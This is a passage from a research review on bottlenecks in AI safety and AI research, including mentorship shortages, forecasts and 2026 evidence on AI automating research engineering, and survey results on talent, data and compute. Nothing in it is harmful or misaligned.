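Respondents also misjudged which single quality their colleagues think makes a researcher most effective. They overestimated the community's preference for high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much others valued a strong work ethic, the ability to collaborate and people skills. This fits the employers' demand for amplifiers, and suggests that people entering the field may have been building the wrong reputation.

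In the written answers, respondents complained of poor coordination, little agreement on strategy, and a small, insular community too influenced by a few prominent thinkers. They also worried that the field had no objective measures of research impact and no good way to correct itself. Berg and colleagues had a language model summarise these answers, so it is unclear how common each complaint was. Without such measures, a whole field can have the same difficulty as the 2022 respondent who could not tell whether an idea was good, and hiring more people to carry out ideas would not solve it.

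### A shortage of supervisors

When MATS repeated its interviews in late 2025, the scarcest people were senior researchers who could supervise others. Technical organisations had talented junior applicants and sometimes the money to hire them, but each senior researcher could mentor only so many people before the quality of supervision suffered. Employers responded by hiring almost exclusively people who could set their own direction and needed little supervision. Some large organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits prevented it.

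The harm a bad hire could do also led employers to rely more on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a colleague they trusted, than on publications and interviews. Some thought even a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell whether a researcher was truly independent or just did well under close supervision.

These accounts describe a bottleneck in supervision. Another supervisor would have allowed an organisation to take on several junior researchers, who would otherwise have added to the load on existing supervisors. The shortage is also slow to fix, because potential supervisors first need somebody to train them.

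Meanwhile, the supply of juniors was growing fast. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed about three years of published material on hiring in the field. Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, even though many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Research managers seemed particularly hard to find. Most people who enter the field want to do research themselves, and Zurek argues that AI safety rewards researchers better than leaders, whereas most companies do the reverse.

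*The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published in January 2026 by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also names research management as a substantial bottleneck. It says that good managers don't need to be great researchers, and that people who have worked as project managers or executive coaches can do the job well.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because its sources overlap. The 80,000 Hours article draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, who also managed and edited the 2024 report and gave direction on the later one. Zurek warns that the review also relies heavily on Kidd and MATS. MATS knows many employers, but it also trains the people they hire, and it interviewed the employers to learn how to improve that training.

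### From execution to judgement

In late 2025, employers still strongly preferred iterators, but they no longer expected that preference to last. According to MATS, organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. In 2024, interviewees had made no consistent prediction about future needs.

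They said this was because AI was taking over the everyday work of running experiments. Employers expected this to disadvantage juniors, even though juniors could now do more on their own, partly because experienced engineers were better at recognising bad AI-written code. Some companies already wanted someone who combined the archetypes, an iterator with exceptional taste.

Employers also found research taste the hardest skill to hire for. Both taste and supervisors are scarce because young researchers usually acquire taste by working with someone who has it.

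The prediction follows from the logic of Amdahl's formula, but the shift is still uncertain. MATS has not formally assessed how well its 2024 findings held up, although the interviewer's impression is that they were right in direction.

Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the shift has already happened, and that the main bottleneck in alignment research is now turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. AI can help brainstorm precise versions of a concern, but a person still has to judge whether they capture the right thing, and Africa thinks this is unlikely to change within 18 months. On this view, funders should stop paying for the capacity to carry out experiments.

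The conclusion goes further than the employers did, since they were still looking for iterators a few months earlier. AI is also starting to come up with ideas as well as carry them out. Agents at Anthropic have found ways to reduce known alignment failures that outperformed experienced researchers' ideas. But those agents worked on failures that people had already defined and could score, and Africa's argument is mainly about the work needed to reach that point.

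A survey from outside the alignment community found a different set of obstacles. Bhatia (2026), in *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development*, asked 121 people with direct experience of working on AI systems for their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work:

| Biggest bottleneck | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Human feedback (quality, scalability and consistency) | 30% |
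| Evaluation | 24% |
| Gaps in theoretical understanding of how models work | 22% |
| Compute and other resources | 15% |

"Human feedback" here means the judgements that developers collect from people to train and test models, not the comments from colleagues that respondents in 2022 said they lacked. Prolific, which published the survey, sells access to people who provide such judgements, so its top result deserves some suspicion. The respondents were also practitioners in general. About half were AI engineers or researchers, and many probably dealt with alignment as part of making a product behave reliably.

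The low figure for compute is harder to attribute to the publisher's interests alone, but it is weak evidence about the largest experiments. Someone who adapts an existing model to a company's needs may rarely run out of processors, while a safety researcher at a frontier AI company may have to compete for them with the teams training the next model.

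## Which research tasks researchers expect AI to speed up

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected AI to take over running experiments before it took over judgement. Machine-learning researchers had predicted the same order more than a year earlier, when AI tools could do much less.

### Forecasts from 2024

Owen asked the eight participants in the Epoch AI interviews which of their tasks AI might automate over the next five years, and what effect this would have. Most stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions.

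Two researchers were pessimistic, expecting AI to help with the easier parts of software engineering but do little for research. P1 argued that predicting the next token, which is how language models learn, is very different from finding a simple truth in messy data. P1 thought a coding assistant could make a researcher at most 20–50% more productive, and considered even that estimate optimistic.

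Four participants expected AI assistants to keep improving and be useful, but thought AI would fully automate few tasks. P4 expected AI mainly to speed up coding.

The other two expected agents to do whole tasks. P7 predicted that researchers would describe what they wanted in ordinary language, and a model would then manage the code, run the experiments and perhaps manage the next training run. Judging by how both researchers described their time, such agents could do at least half of the work these two were doing in 2024.

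Despite these differences, all eight expected AI to automate implementation, such as coding and debugging, before it could create hypotheses or analyse results. Owen lists writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs among the easier tasks. A researcher can usually check whether a bug is fixed, so an agent that sometimes fails is still useful. High-level planning and analysis are among the harder tasks because they require reasoning about new situations. Detailed planning, performance engineering and organising large training runs fall in between, either because participants disagreed or because much of the knowledge they require isn't in public text.

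### The obstacles they named

Participants named five weaknesses that limited AI's ability to speed up research. Some participants expected a weakness to shrink substantially within five years, as the third column shows.

| Obstacle | Raised by | Expected it to shrink | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | An agent reports that a new method failed, and nobody knows whether the method or the agent's code was at fault |
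| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 | A model scores 75%, and the agent must find its own way to reach 80% |
| Long-context reasoning | 3 | 1 | A model accepts an entire code repository as input but cannot make good use of it |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 | A programmer needs an abstraction that suits both deep learning and the hardware |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 | A training method works at very large scale although it never worked on small models |

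An agent that usually succeeds may still save little time if its unreliability means someone has to inspect all of its work, and inspection takes nearly as long as doing the work. P2 had already had this problem with coding assistants, whose errors took time to debug. P2 also said that human engineers were better than AI at explaining what a piece of code was meant to do.

P8 was concerned that researchers learn from writing the code themselves, and better AI would not remove that concern. Three participants also wondered whether companies would rather use their processors for experiments than for agents.

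### Two test tasks

Owen also showed participants two tasks that other groups were developing as tests for AI agents. Both were too hard for the AI systems of 2024 but easier than an unsolved research problem.

In one task, the agent receives a language model's code and weights (the numbers the model has learned). It must replace the ordinary attention with sparse attention, train the altered model further and measure how well it performs. This tests whether an agent can carry out a well-defined experiment from start to finish.

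The other task is to fix a concurrency bug in a machine-learning program that uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on its graphics processors. A program can put its calculations in several queues, called streams, which the processor works through at the same time. If one stream reads a result before another has finished writing it, the program may fail, perhaps only on some runs, because the fault depends on timing.

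Five of the eight thought that an AI able to do work like the sparse-attention task would significantly accelerate AI R&D, and six thought the same about an AI able to do work like the debugging task.

The doubters mostly thought the tasks were too easy to represent research. P8 did not think sparse attention was complicated to implement. P7 pointed out that an experiment can be "well-defined" because the training data contains similar examples, or because the agent gets the same documentation as a person would. An agent that depended on similar examples would be less useful for new research, which has few of them. Three participants said bugs that cause explicit errors are easier to trace than bugs that let a program run smoothly but produce wrong results. But three also thought help with fairly easy bugs could make a real difference.

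The two pessimists about automation also doubted that an AI able to do these tasks would speed up research much. They may therefore have expected as much technical progress as everyone else and disagreed only about how heavily research depends on such tasks. Counting solved benchmarks cannot settle that disagreement. P1 thought research could suddenly accelerate if AI began to replace researchers' labour instead of assisting it, so the 20–50% ceiling applied only to AI assistants.

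### The three stages described in 2025

Field and colleagues interviewed their 25 researchers in August and September 2025, when coding agents were already in everyday use. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked 14 main questions about how AI would accelerate AI R&D, how companies would use such systems, and what the risks were.

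Some of the 182 people invited had published on recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could repeatedly build better versions of themselves. The interviewers also asked participants to suggest colleagues who would disagree with them, which widened the range of opinion. Even so, a larger share of the sample than of the profession probably has developed views on automation.

Seventeen participants described a similar progression, which Field and colleagues divide into three stages. In the first, AI tools speed up researchers' work while people oversee all of it. In the second, AI handles parts of a research project on its own and people set the direction. In the third, AI carries out complete research cycles, from hypothesis to result. One professor predicted that people would then be the bottleneck and that companies would do everything they could to remove them.

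The boundary between the first two stages is vague. One company researcher illustrated the first with a tool that made coding five times as fast, and the second with one that gave a three- to fivefold speedup. Another company researcher thought a model that is really good at coding is already almost good enough at machine-learning research, which could make the last step short. However, fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit.

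Four participants proposed tracking progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half the time. METR had introduced the measure a few months earlier. Participants said that systems at the time could manage tasks of one to two hours, and they looked ahead to research projects of 40 hours or more. One company researcher assumed a doubling every four months and thought 40 hours might be five doublings away, which would be spring or summer 2027.

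### Why company and academic researchers disagreed

Participants also discussed whether there was a fairly clear path from the systems of 2025 to automated AI research. Most researchers at frontier companies thought there was, and expected incremental improvements to be enough. Academics were more divided, and several saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Former company employees had mixed views, while people from nonprofits and the rest of industry mostly saw major obstacles.

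One exception was a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. The professor thought that much of AI research is a search through an enormous number of choices about how to train a model, and that AI can run that search if it has enough compute and feedback on the results. A doctoral student objected that current language models would not come up with paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas will turn out that way. The two were describing different parts of research. A search needs a way to measure progress, and by the student's account, the most important ideas can't be measured that way at the start.

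Participants offered several explanations for the split:

- People inside the companies have watched AI improve at first hand. A former company researcher said that staff there remember the objections of two and four years earlier, which turned out to be wrong.
- Academic culture rewards scepticism. One professor said that people who do not criticise seem not to know enough, and a doctoral student said that raising an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress feeds on itself, could make someone look like a crackpot. At the companies, leaders encourage such discussions.
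- Strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies.
- Companies depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate.

If company staff are more confident because they have seen better evidence, outsiders have a reason to move towards their view. They don't if the staff were already confident when they joined, or if they are confident because it helps to raise money. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Former employees would be the most useful people to ask, since they have seen the inside of a company and no longer answer to it, but four people with mixed views are too few to tell us much.

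The classification was also fairly rough. Claude used the transcripts to sort participants by position, and a single interviewer developed the wider themes, so there was no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed.

### The CSET workshop

In July 2025, CSET held a day and a half of closed discussion on automated AI R&D with people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI seemed to be most valuable in engineering, especially coding. A successful machine-learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken hours. A company employee was using AI to build around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have made without it.

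Participants with strong views about the future fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- In an explosion, AI does a growing share of the work, each advance speeds up the next, and the remaining obstacles soon fall.
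- In a fizzle, AI also does a growing share, but the additional research improves AI too little to keep the process going.
- Under Amdahl's law, the tasks AI cannot do, such as devising a whole new research programme, hold back the total.
- In an expanding pie, people keep discovering that progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Research may move very fast, but people remain central to it.

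AI could take over most of the coding under any of the four pictures, so if this happens, as Owen's participants broadly expected, it won't show which picture is right.

Both groups at the workshop could also explain away evidence that conflicted with their expectations. Models in 2025 had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. Rapid automation is just as ambiguous, because the tasks AI masters early may be unusually easy to specify and score.

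Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI progresses from engineering to conducting experiments, then to having ideas, and finally to strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for having ideas or for strategy and leadership, and warn that evidence about these tasks may appear only shortly before full automation.

### Engineering and experiments by late 2026

AI has improved at coding faster than most of Owen's participants expected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Before early 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

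The same document describes a debugging job that resembles Owen's second test but was probably harder. A routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little other information. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would normally take two to three days.

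AI has also improved quickly at performance engineering, which Owen had listed among the uncertain cases. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Speed is easy to measure, though, so the workshop's sceptics would expect early success on tasks like this.

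*Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 essay by Jack Clark of Anthropic, collects several public benchmarks that show a similar trend for experiments. On CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce the results of published papers by rerunning their code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. PostTrainBench measures how well agents improve small language models through further training, compared with versions produced by researchers at the companies that made the models. In spring 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, against 51% for the researchers' versions. Clark concludes that AI could automate vast parts of AI engineering and perhaps all of it.

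In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is close to what P7 predicted in 2024 and to the ability the sparse-attention task was meant to test. Anthropic's staff also began to let agents work alone for longer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that agents completed 1% of the company's R&D work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

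These results already exceed the prediction that AI would help mainly with easy software engineering. They also exceed the middle forecast, at least at the leading companies, where AI now does much more than assist with coding. The optimists' five-year forecast has nearly come true with three years left. P7's forecast is still unsettled on one point, whether a model can manage an entire frontier training run. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

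The company researcher's timetable for 40-hour tasks was, if anything, too slow. Doubling every four months from one or two hours would have given four to eight hours by spring 2026, but METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

The pessimists' doubts about the effect on research have held up better than their doubts about AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast. This does not rule out P1's upper limit of 50%.

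### Reliability in 2026

Half of the participants who raised reliability in 2024 expected it to improve substantially within five years, and it has. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. However, another copy of Claude judges this, and the rate can also change when staff give Claude different work.

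At OpenAI, people still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's success rates exclude tasks with unclear outcomes, which may include some of the cases P5 worried about, where nobody can tell whether the idea or the agent failed.

Hard bugs also remain a problem. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. This supports the 2024 participants who insisted that bugs vary greatly in difficulty and that one CUDA error could not represent them all.

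AI models did less well in an outside test than in the companies' own records. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest available, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch does not train frontier models, so its tasks differ from those at Anthropic or OpenAI. Those companies also have the advantage of being able to adapt their models and tools to their own research, as Toner and colleagues had pointed out.

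### Planning, analysis and direction

Automation has broadly followed the order that all eight of Owen's participants predicted. At OpenAI, agents write most of the code, while people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments but remains far behind them at choosing goals.

The boundary between implementation and the rest of research is less clear than it was in 2024, though. In an Anthropic project published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers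 closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

Owen's participants said creating hypotheses would be one of the last things AI automated. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which made an open question more like the professor's search. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale production models. A doctoral student in the Field interviews had asked for an AI that goes further by proposing a new approach to post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training, and showing that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters.

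Analysis is harder to assess. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had followed an unhelpful direction, gave Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the person's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Claude therefore improved at decisions that depend on interpreting earlier results, which participants in 2024 had expected to be hard to automate. The figures do not show that Claude generally chooses better than researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when the person had gone wrong.

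By late 2026, the leading companies had reached the second of the stages that Field's participants described. The third has appeared only on a small scale. Chan and colleagues mention a system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. They also extend recent trends to estimate that by mid-2028 AI will automate AI R&D projects that last months. Clark estimates at least a 60% chance of AI R&D without human involvement by the end of 2028.

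Researchers still disagree about whether such a system would need radical new ideas. Clark's impression in May 2026 was that AI could not yet produce such ideas in AI research, but might not need to. Clark argues that most progress comes from scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. If so, the company researchers of 2025 were right that incremental improvement is enough. But success at incremental work does not answer the academics' objection, which was about the rare ideas.

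## Talent, data and compute in surveys of the wider field

The automation forecasts came from a few dozen people. CSET and AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, have asked hundreds or thousands of researchers which inputs their work and their field depend on.

When CSET surveyed AI researchers in 2022, the United States was considering proposals totaling $2.25 billion for a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers shared computing power and data. Gelles and colleagues wanted to test the belief behind the proposals, which was that AI researchers lacked compute more than anything else. Most respondents were more concerned about people and data than about compute.

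### Who answered CSET's survey

CSET tested the questionnaire on random samples of 500 researchers in late spring, then sent it to the rest of its list in June. A screening question excluded anyone who did not build, develop, study or maintain AI systems at least some of the time. The survey had 30 to 35 multiple-choice questions and one open-ended question, and the median respondent finished it in eight minutes.

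Gelles and colleagues do not give a response rate, but their 533 complete and partial responses amount to about 1.7% of the 31,066 addresses they collected. Some of those addresses had probably stopped working, since they came from papers going back to 2016, but the true rate must still have been very low. The percentages could therefore be quite inaccurate if people with a particular view of computing were more likely to reply.

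Of the 410 people who completed the survey, 274 worked in academia, 120 in industry and 14 in government. Most of the industry group (84) worked at companies with more than 500 employees, a category that includes many companies besides the frontier AI companies. Respondents could choose more than one field, and the most common were computer vision (151 people) and language processing (143), followed by reinforcement learning (80) and robotics (72).

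### Importance and spending

Respondents thought of the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field. For that project, 90% rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data.

The wording favoured talent, because almost any research project needs specialised knowledge, while many can succeed with a moderate amount of compute and a public dataset. A respondent who could not have worked without compute might still have said that *large* amounts of it were unimportant.

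Asked what they would spend a doubled budget on first, 52% of respondents chose hiring researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth chose more or better compute, and a similar share chose collecting or cleaning data. This gives some support to the AI safety employers who told MATS they were short of people.

Respondents gave a different order when they selected resources that the government could usefully provide:

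| Resource | Respondents who selected it |
|---|---|
| Grant funding | 325 |
| Compute | 268 |
| Data | 238 |
| Technical staff | 148 |
| Guidelines, standards and frameworks | 124 |

Compute came well ahead of technical staff, even though most respondents would have spent their own money on people. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers want resources they can use flexibly. Any project can use a processor, but a government engineer chosen by someone else may not have the skills a project needs. Grants let researchers hire for themselves. Several respondents also doubted that a government computing service would stay up to date or accessible.

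### Projects that changed for lack of something

Respondents rated on a five-point scale how often shortages had changed their plans over the past two years. On average, they had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. They had also revised projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute, but about as often for lack of researchers as for lack of compute.

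Too little compute had led 76% of respondents to revise a project at least "sometimes", but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of them must have revised projects this often without ever rejecting one for lack of compute.

This makes sense because researchers can usually use less compute. Someone short of processors can train a smaller model, repeat each experiment three times instead of ten, or test on fewer datasets. Researchers often can't compromise this way when the medical records they need are confidential or the only person who understands the method has left. A shortage of data or people is therefore more likely than a shortage of compute to stop a project.

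Scaling down a project may also make it worse. One respondent complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers lacked the compute to run more. CSET counted how often plans changed but didn't measure how much value was lost each time, so its counts can't show which shortage did the most damage.

### Past and future progress

Respondents also said how much they agreed that each of five factors had driven progress in AI as a whole over the past decade, and would drive it over the next.

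| Factor | Strongly agreed for the past decade | Strongly agreed for the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. When respondents looked back over the whole field, they ranked compute first and the number of researchers near the bottom, the reverse of their priorities for their own projects. These rankings are compatible, since a researcher can believe that large training runs drove progress in AI and still need another colleague more than additional compute.

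### Heavy users of compute

Respondents who used more compute were more concerned that a lack of it would stop them from contributing to AI research over the next decade, and academics among the heaviest users were the most concerned. CSET measured use by the GPU-hours that went into each person's most compute-intensive project of the past five years. Heavier users had also changed their plans more often because they lacked compute and, CSET reports, were more likely to make it their first spending priority.

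Differences between academia and industry were smaller. Academics had spent significantly less than people in industry on compute for their largest project but reported about as many GPU-hours. One reason is that 82% of academics, compared with 52% in industry, used machines on their own premises, which may cost a project nothing. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access over the past two years. They were not significantly more worried about the future, though, and most did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for a company.

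Academic and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours, but they may still have used different amounts of computing power. An hour on an old graphics card provides much less computation than an hour on the newest one, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using cheaper, slower cards. Also, 18% of industry researchers reported neither hours nor cost, twice the share of academics.

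Gelles and colleagues offer self-selection as one explanation for the heavy users' concern. People who choose a field or method that needs a lot of compute are then limited by its supply. If so, heavy users would also be the quickest to take up government-provided compute, and a programme meant to spread access could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

### How far to trust the headline

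CSET's result is often shortened to "talent matters more than compute", which doesn't specify the kind of talent. The 52% who would have hired first include some who wanted researchers and others who wanted programmers or engineers. The survey therefore doesn't show which of the two bottlenecks described by Owen's participants, planning or engineering, matters more.

The distinction has become more important since 2022. Coding agents, which need compute to run, now do much of the work that a respondent might have hired a programmer to do in 2022. Some of the demand for talent that CSET recorded may therefore have become demand for compute.

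Another difficulty is that researchers choose projects that suit the resources they have. One respondent would have loved more computing resources but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of them. In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita say that academics with little compute have settled into subfields and projects that need little, and that this is probably the key to their findings. They add that more compute might still help the next group of researchers, or make it possible to solve problems that can't be solved now.

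Their explanation limits what can be concluded from the survey, though it does not make the answers wrong. Researchers who have already adapted to the compute they have may benefit more from another colleague than from more machines, but their answers do not show what they would study with a hundred times the compute.

The survey also closed four months before the release of ChatGPT, when large language models were not yet the centre of the field and many respondents worked on problems that needed only a few graphics cards. Respondents expected compute to matter less over the coming decade, but leading developers have continued to increase their use of it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the training compute of notable AI models has been doubling about every five months, roughly a fivefold increase each year. This does not refute the respondents, because algorithms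 may have improved even faster, but work at the frontier now requires far more compute than it did in 2022.

### What a decade with less of each input would have cost

AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, mainly about when AI will reach certain abilities and how dangerous it might be. It has also asked how much slower progress would have been with less of inputs such as research effort. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), participants imagined, for example, that the past decade had seen half as much research effort, with 500 researchers in place of every 1,000, and estimated how much less AI capabilities would have progressed. Each person answered three of the question's five parts, chosen at random, so each part received only 59 to 71 answers.

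AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the question. That round ran from June to August, almost exactly when CSET was collecting its main responses, and 738 people took part, 17% of those contacted. The median answers were:

| Imagined change over the past decade | Less progress, 2016 | Less progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% | 60% |
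| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training datasets | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

In both years, respondents thought the field could best have spared researchers. In the same summer, CSET's respondents most wanted to hire them.

In its budget question, CSET asked about adding a little to one project, while AI Impacts asked about removing a lot from the whole field. A laboratory that hires someone from a rival speeds up its own project but doesn't add a researcher to the field. When hundreds of people pursue similar ideas, half as many might still make well over half of the discoveries. Cheaper hardware, by contrast, helps every laboratory at once. CSET's respondents made much the same judgement about the field's past, with more of them crediting compute than the number of researchers.

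AI Impacts' question also gives estimates of how much each input contributed, which CSET's ratings do not. These estimates need to be compared carefully because the imagined cuts are unequal. Researcher effort falls by half, but hardware becomes only 5 times cheaper over the decade instead of 20, so by the end a given budget buys a quarter as much compute as it really did.

In the 2022 median answer, halving researcher effort leaves 75% of the progress. If each halving of compute did the same, two halvings would leave about 56% (75% of 75%), a loss of 44%. By this rough correction, the larger cut in compute accounts for a little over half of the gap between 25% and 60%. This overcorrects, because hardware would have been four times as expensive only at the end of the decade. Respondents therefore probably thought that progress depended more on compute than on the number of researchers, though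 the difference is smaller than the table suggests.

The respondents thought that halving all funding would have reduced progress less than halving the effort spent on datasets alone. This answer is harder to interpret, because funding pays for datasets as well as people and machines. Respondents may have assumed that a field with less money would have protected its most valuable work and cut the rest. They may also have been guessing, since nobody could observe how the decade would have gone with these cuts.

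AI Impacts asked again in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, in a survey with 2,778 respondents and a 15% response rate. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the slower fall in hardware costs again had the largest estimated effect, and that respondents considered all five inputs substantial.

But opinions varied widely on every input. There were more answers of 0% and 100% than Grace and colleagues expected, and they suspect some people misunderstood the question. For example, someone might have answered 100% for hardware because AI research is impossible without computers. People from industry were also less likely to respond than academics, so the result gives limited evidence about the companies that buy the most compute.

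AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its headline results are about the timing and risks of advanced AI. Even if it also covered inputs, it adds little about the largest companies. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, staff of frontier AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The response rate had also fallen to 10%.

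### Academics' access to compute since 2022

More recent evidence describes how much compute academics have, but not what they would give up to get more. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing (renting processors over the internet).

A typical academic's four GPUs in 2024 would have provided about 35,000 GPU-hours if they ran continuously for a year. CSET's group of heaviest users began at 50,000 hours for a single project, and the typical academic had no cloud budget to make up the difference. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and Epoch AI found none that came from academia. Universities and companies no longer have similar access to compute at the top of the range, whatever CSET's respondents reported about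 GPU-hours in 2022.

Shared public machines have not made access equal within academia either. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities (the US category for the most research-active universities) made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. This is consistent with Gelles and colleagues' concern that the people already best equipped would make the most use of any new computing resources.

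Studies of published papers give a more mixed picture of how much the difference matters. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other systems build on. It found that papers that used more compute tended to receive more citations. Compute was not strongly correlated with whether the researchers worked in academia or industry, which resembles CSET's finding. By contrast, a 2026 study of papers from leading language-processing conferences is titled *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*.

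The two results are compatible, since extra compute can raise a paper's average chance of success without guaranteeing it. The correlation with citations also does not show that compute produced them, because well-known groups may attract both grants and readers. Neither study can include papers that nobody wrote because the experiments were too expensive, and CSET's record of rejected projects has the same gap.

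Since 2022, nobody appears to have repeated CSET's questions about budgets and changed plans. The closest later result is from Bhatia's survey of AI practitioners, few of whom considered compute their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work. CSET's findings probably still hold for researchers whose projects fit on a few GPUs. They are much less likely to hold for academics who want to train or study large models, because heavy users of compute were already the most concerned in CSET's survey, and such work now needs far more compute.

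That picture may never have applied outside the United States. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), which draws on students, developers and officials, describes a severe shortage of GPUs at universities. One former student had learned to derive by hand the method used to train neural networks, but lacked the intuition that comes from watching models learn and fail. A junior developer missed a prototype deadline at work because they had no practical experience with GPUs. The shortage of compute had led to what an employer would have seen as a shortage of talent.

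## Compute for experiments at frontier AI companies

Researchers at frontier AI companies often name compute when interviewers ask what would limit their work, even though they have far more processors than anyone at a university. They mean experiment compute, the processor time available for research runs. The most detailed account comes from five interviews that Forethought conducted in March 2024 and published a year later.

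### The Forethought scenario

In Forethought's scenario, a company has 30 AI copies of each employee. The copies have that employee's skills and think 30 times as fast, so the company can do 900 times as much thinking. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at the rate of recent years, and the copies don't reduce it because they run on extra processors.

That last condition is generous, given that three of the eight people Owen interviewed doubted there would be compute to spare for agents.

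Most of Forethought's interviewees said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said their experiments were already queued for processors, so more labour would not speed up the work enormously. Another could list many possible improvements, including changes to the model's design, its training data and the precision of its arithmetic, but each would still need testing.

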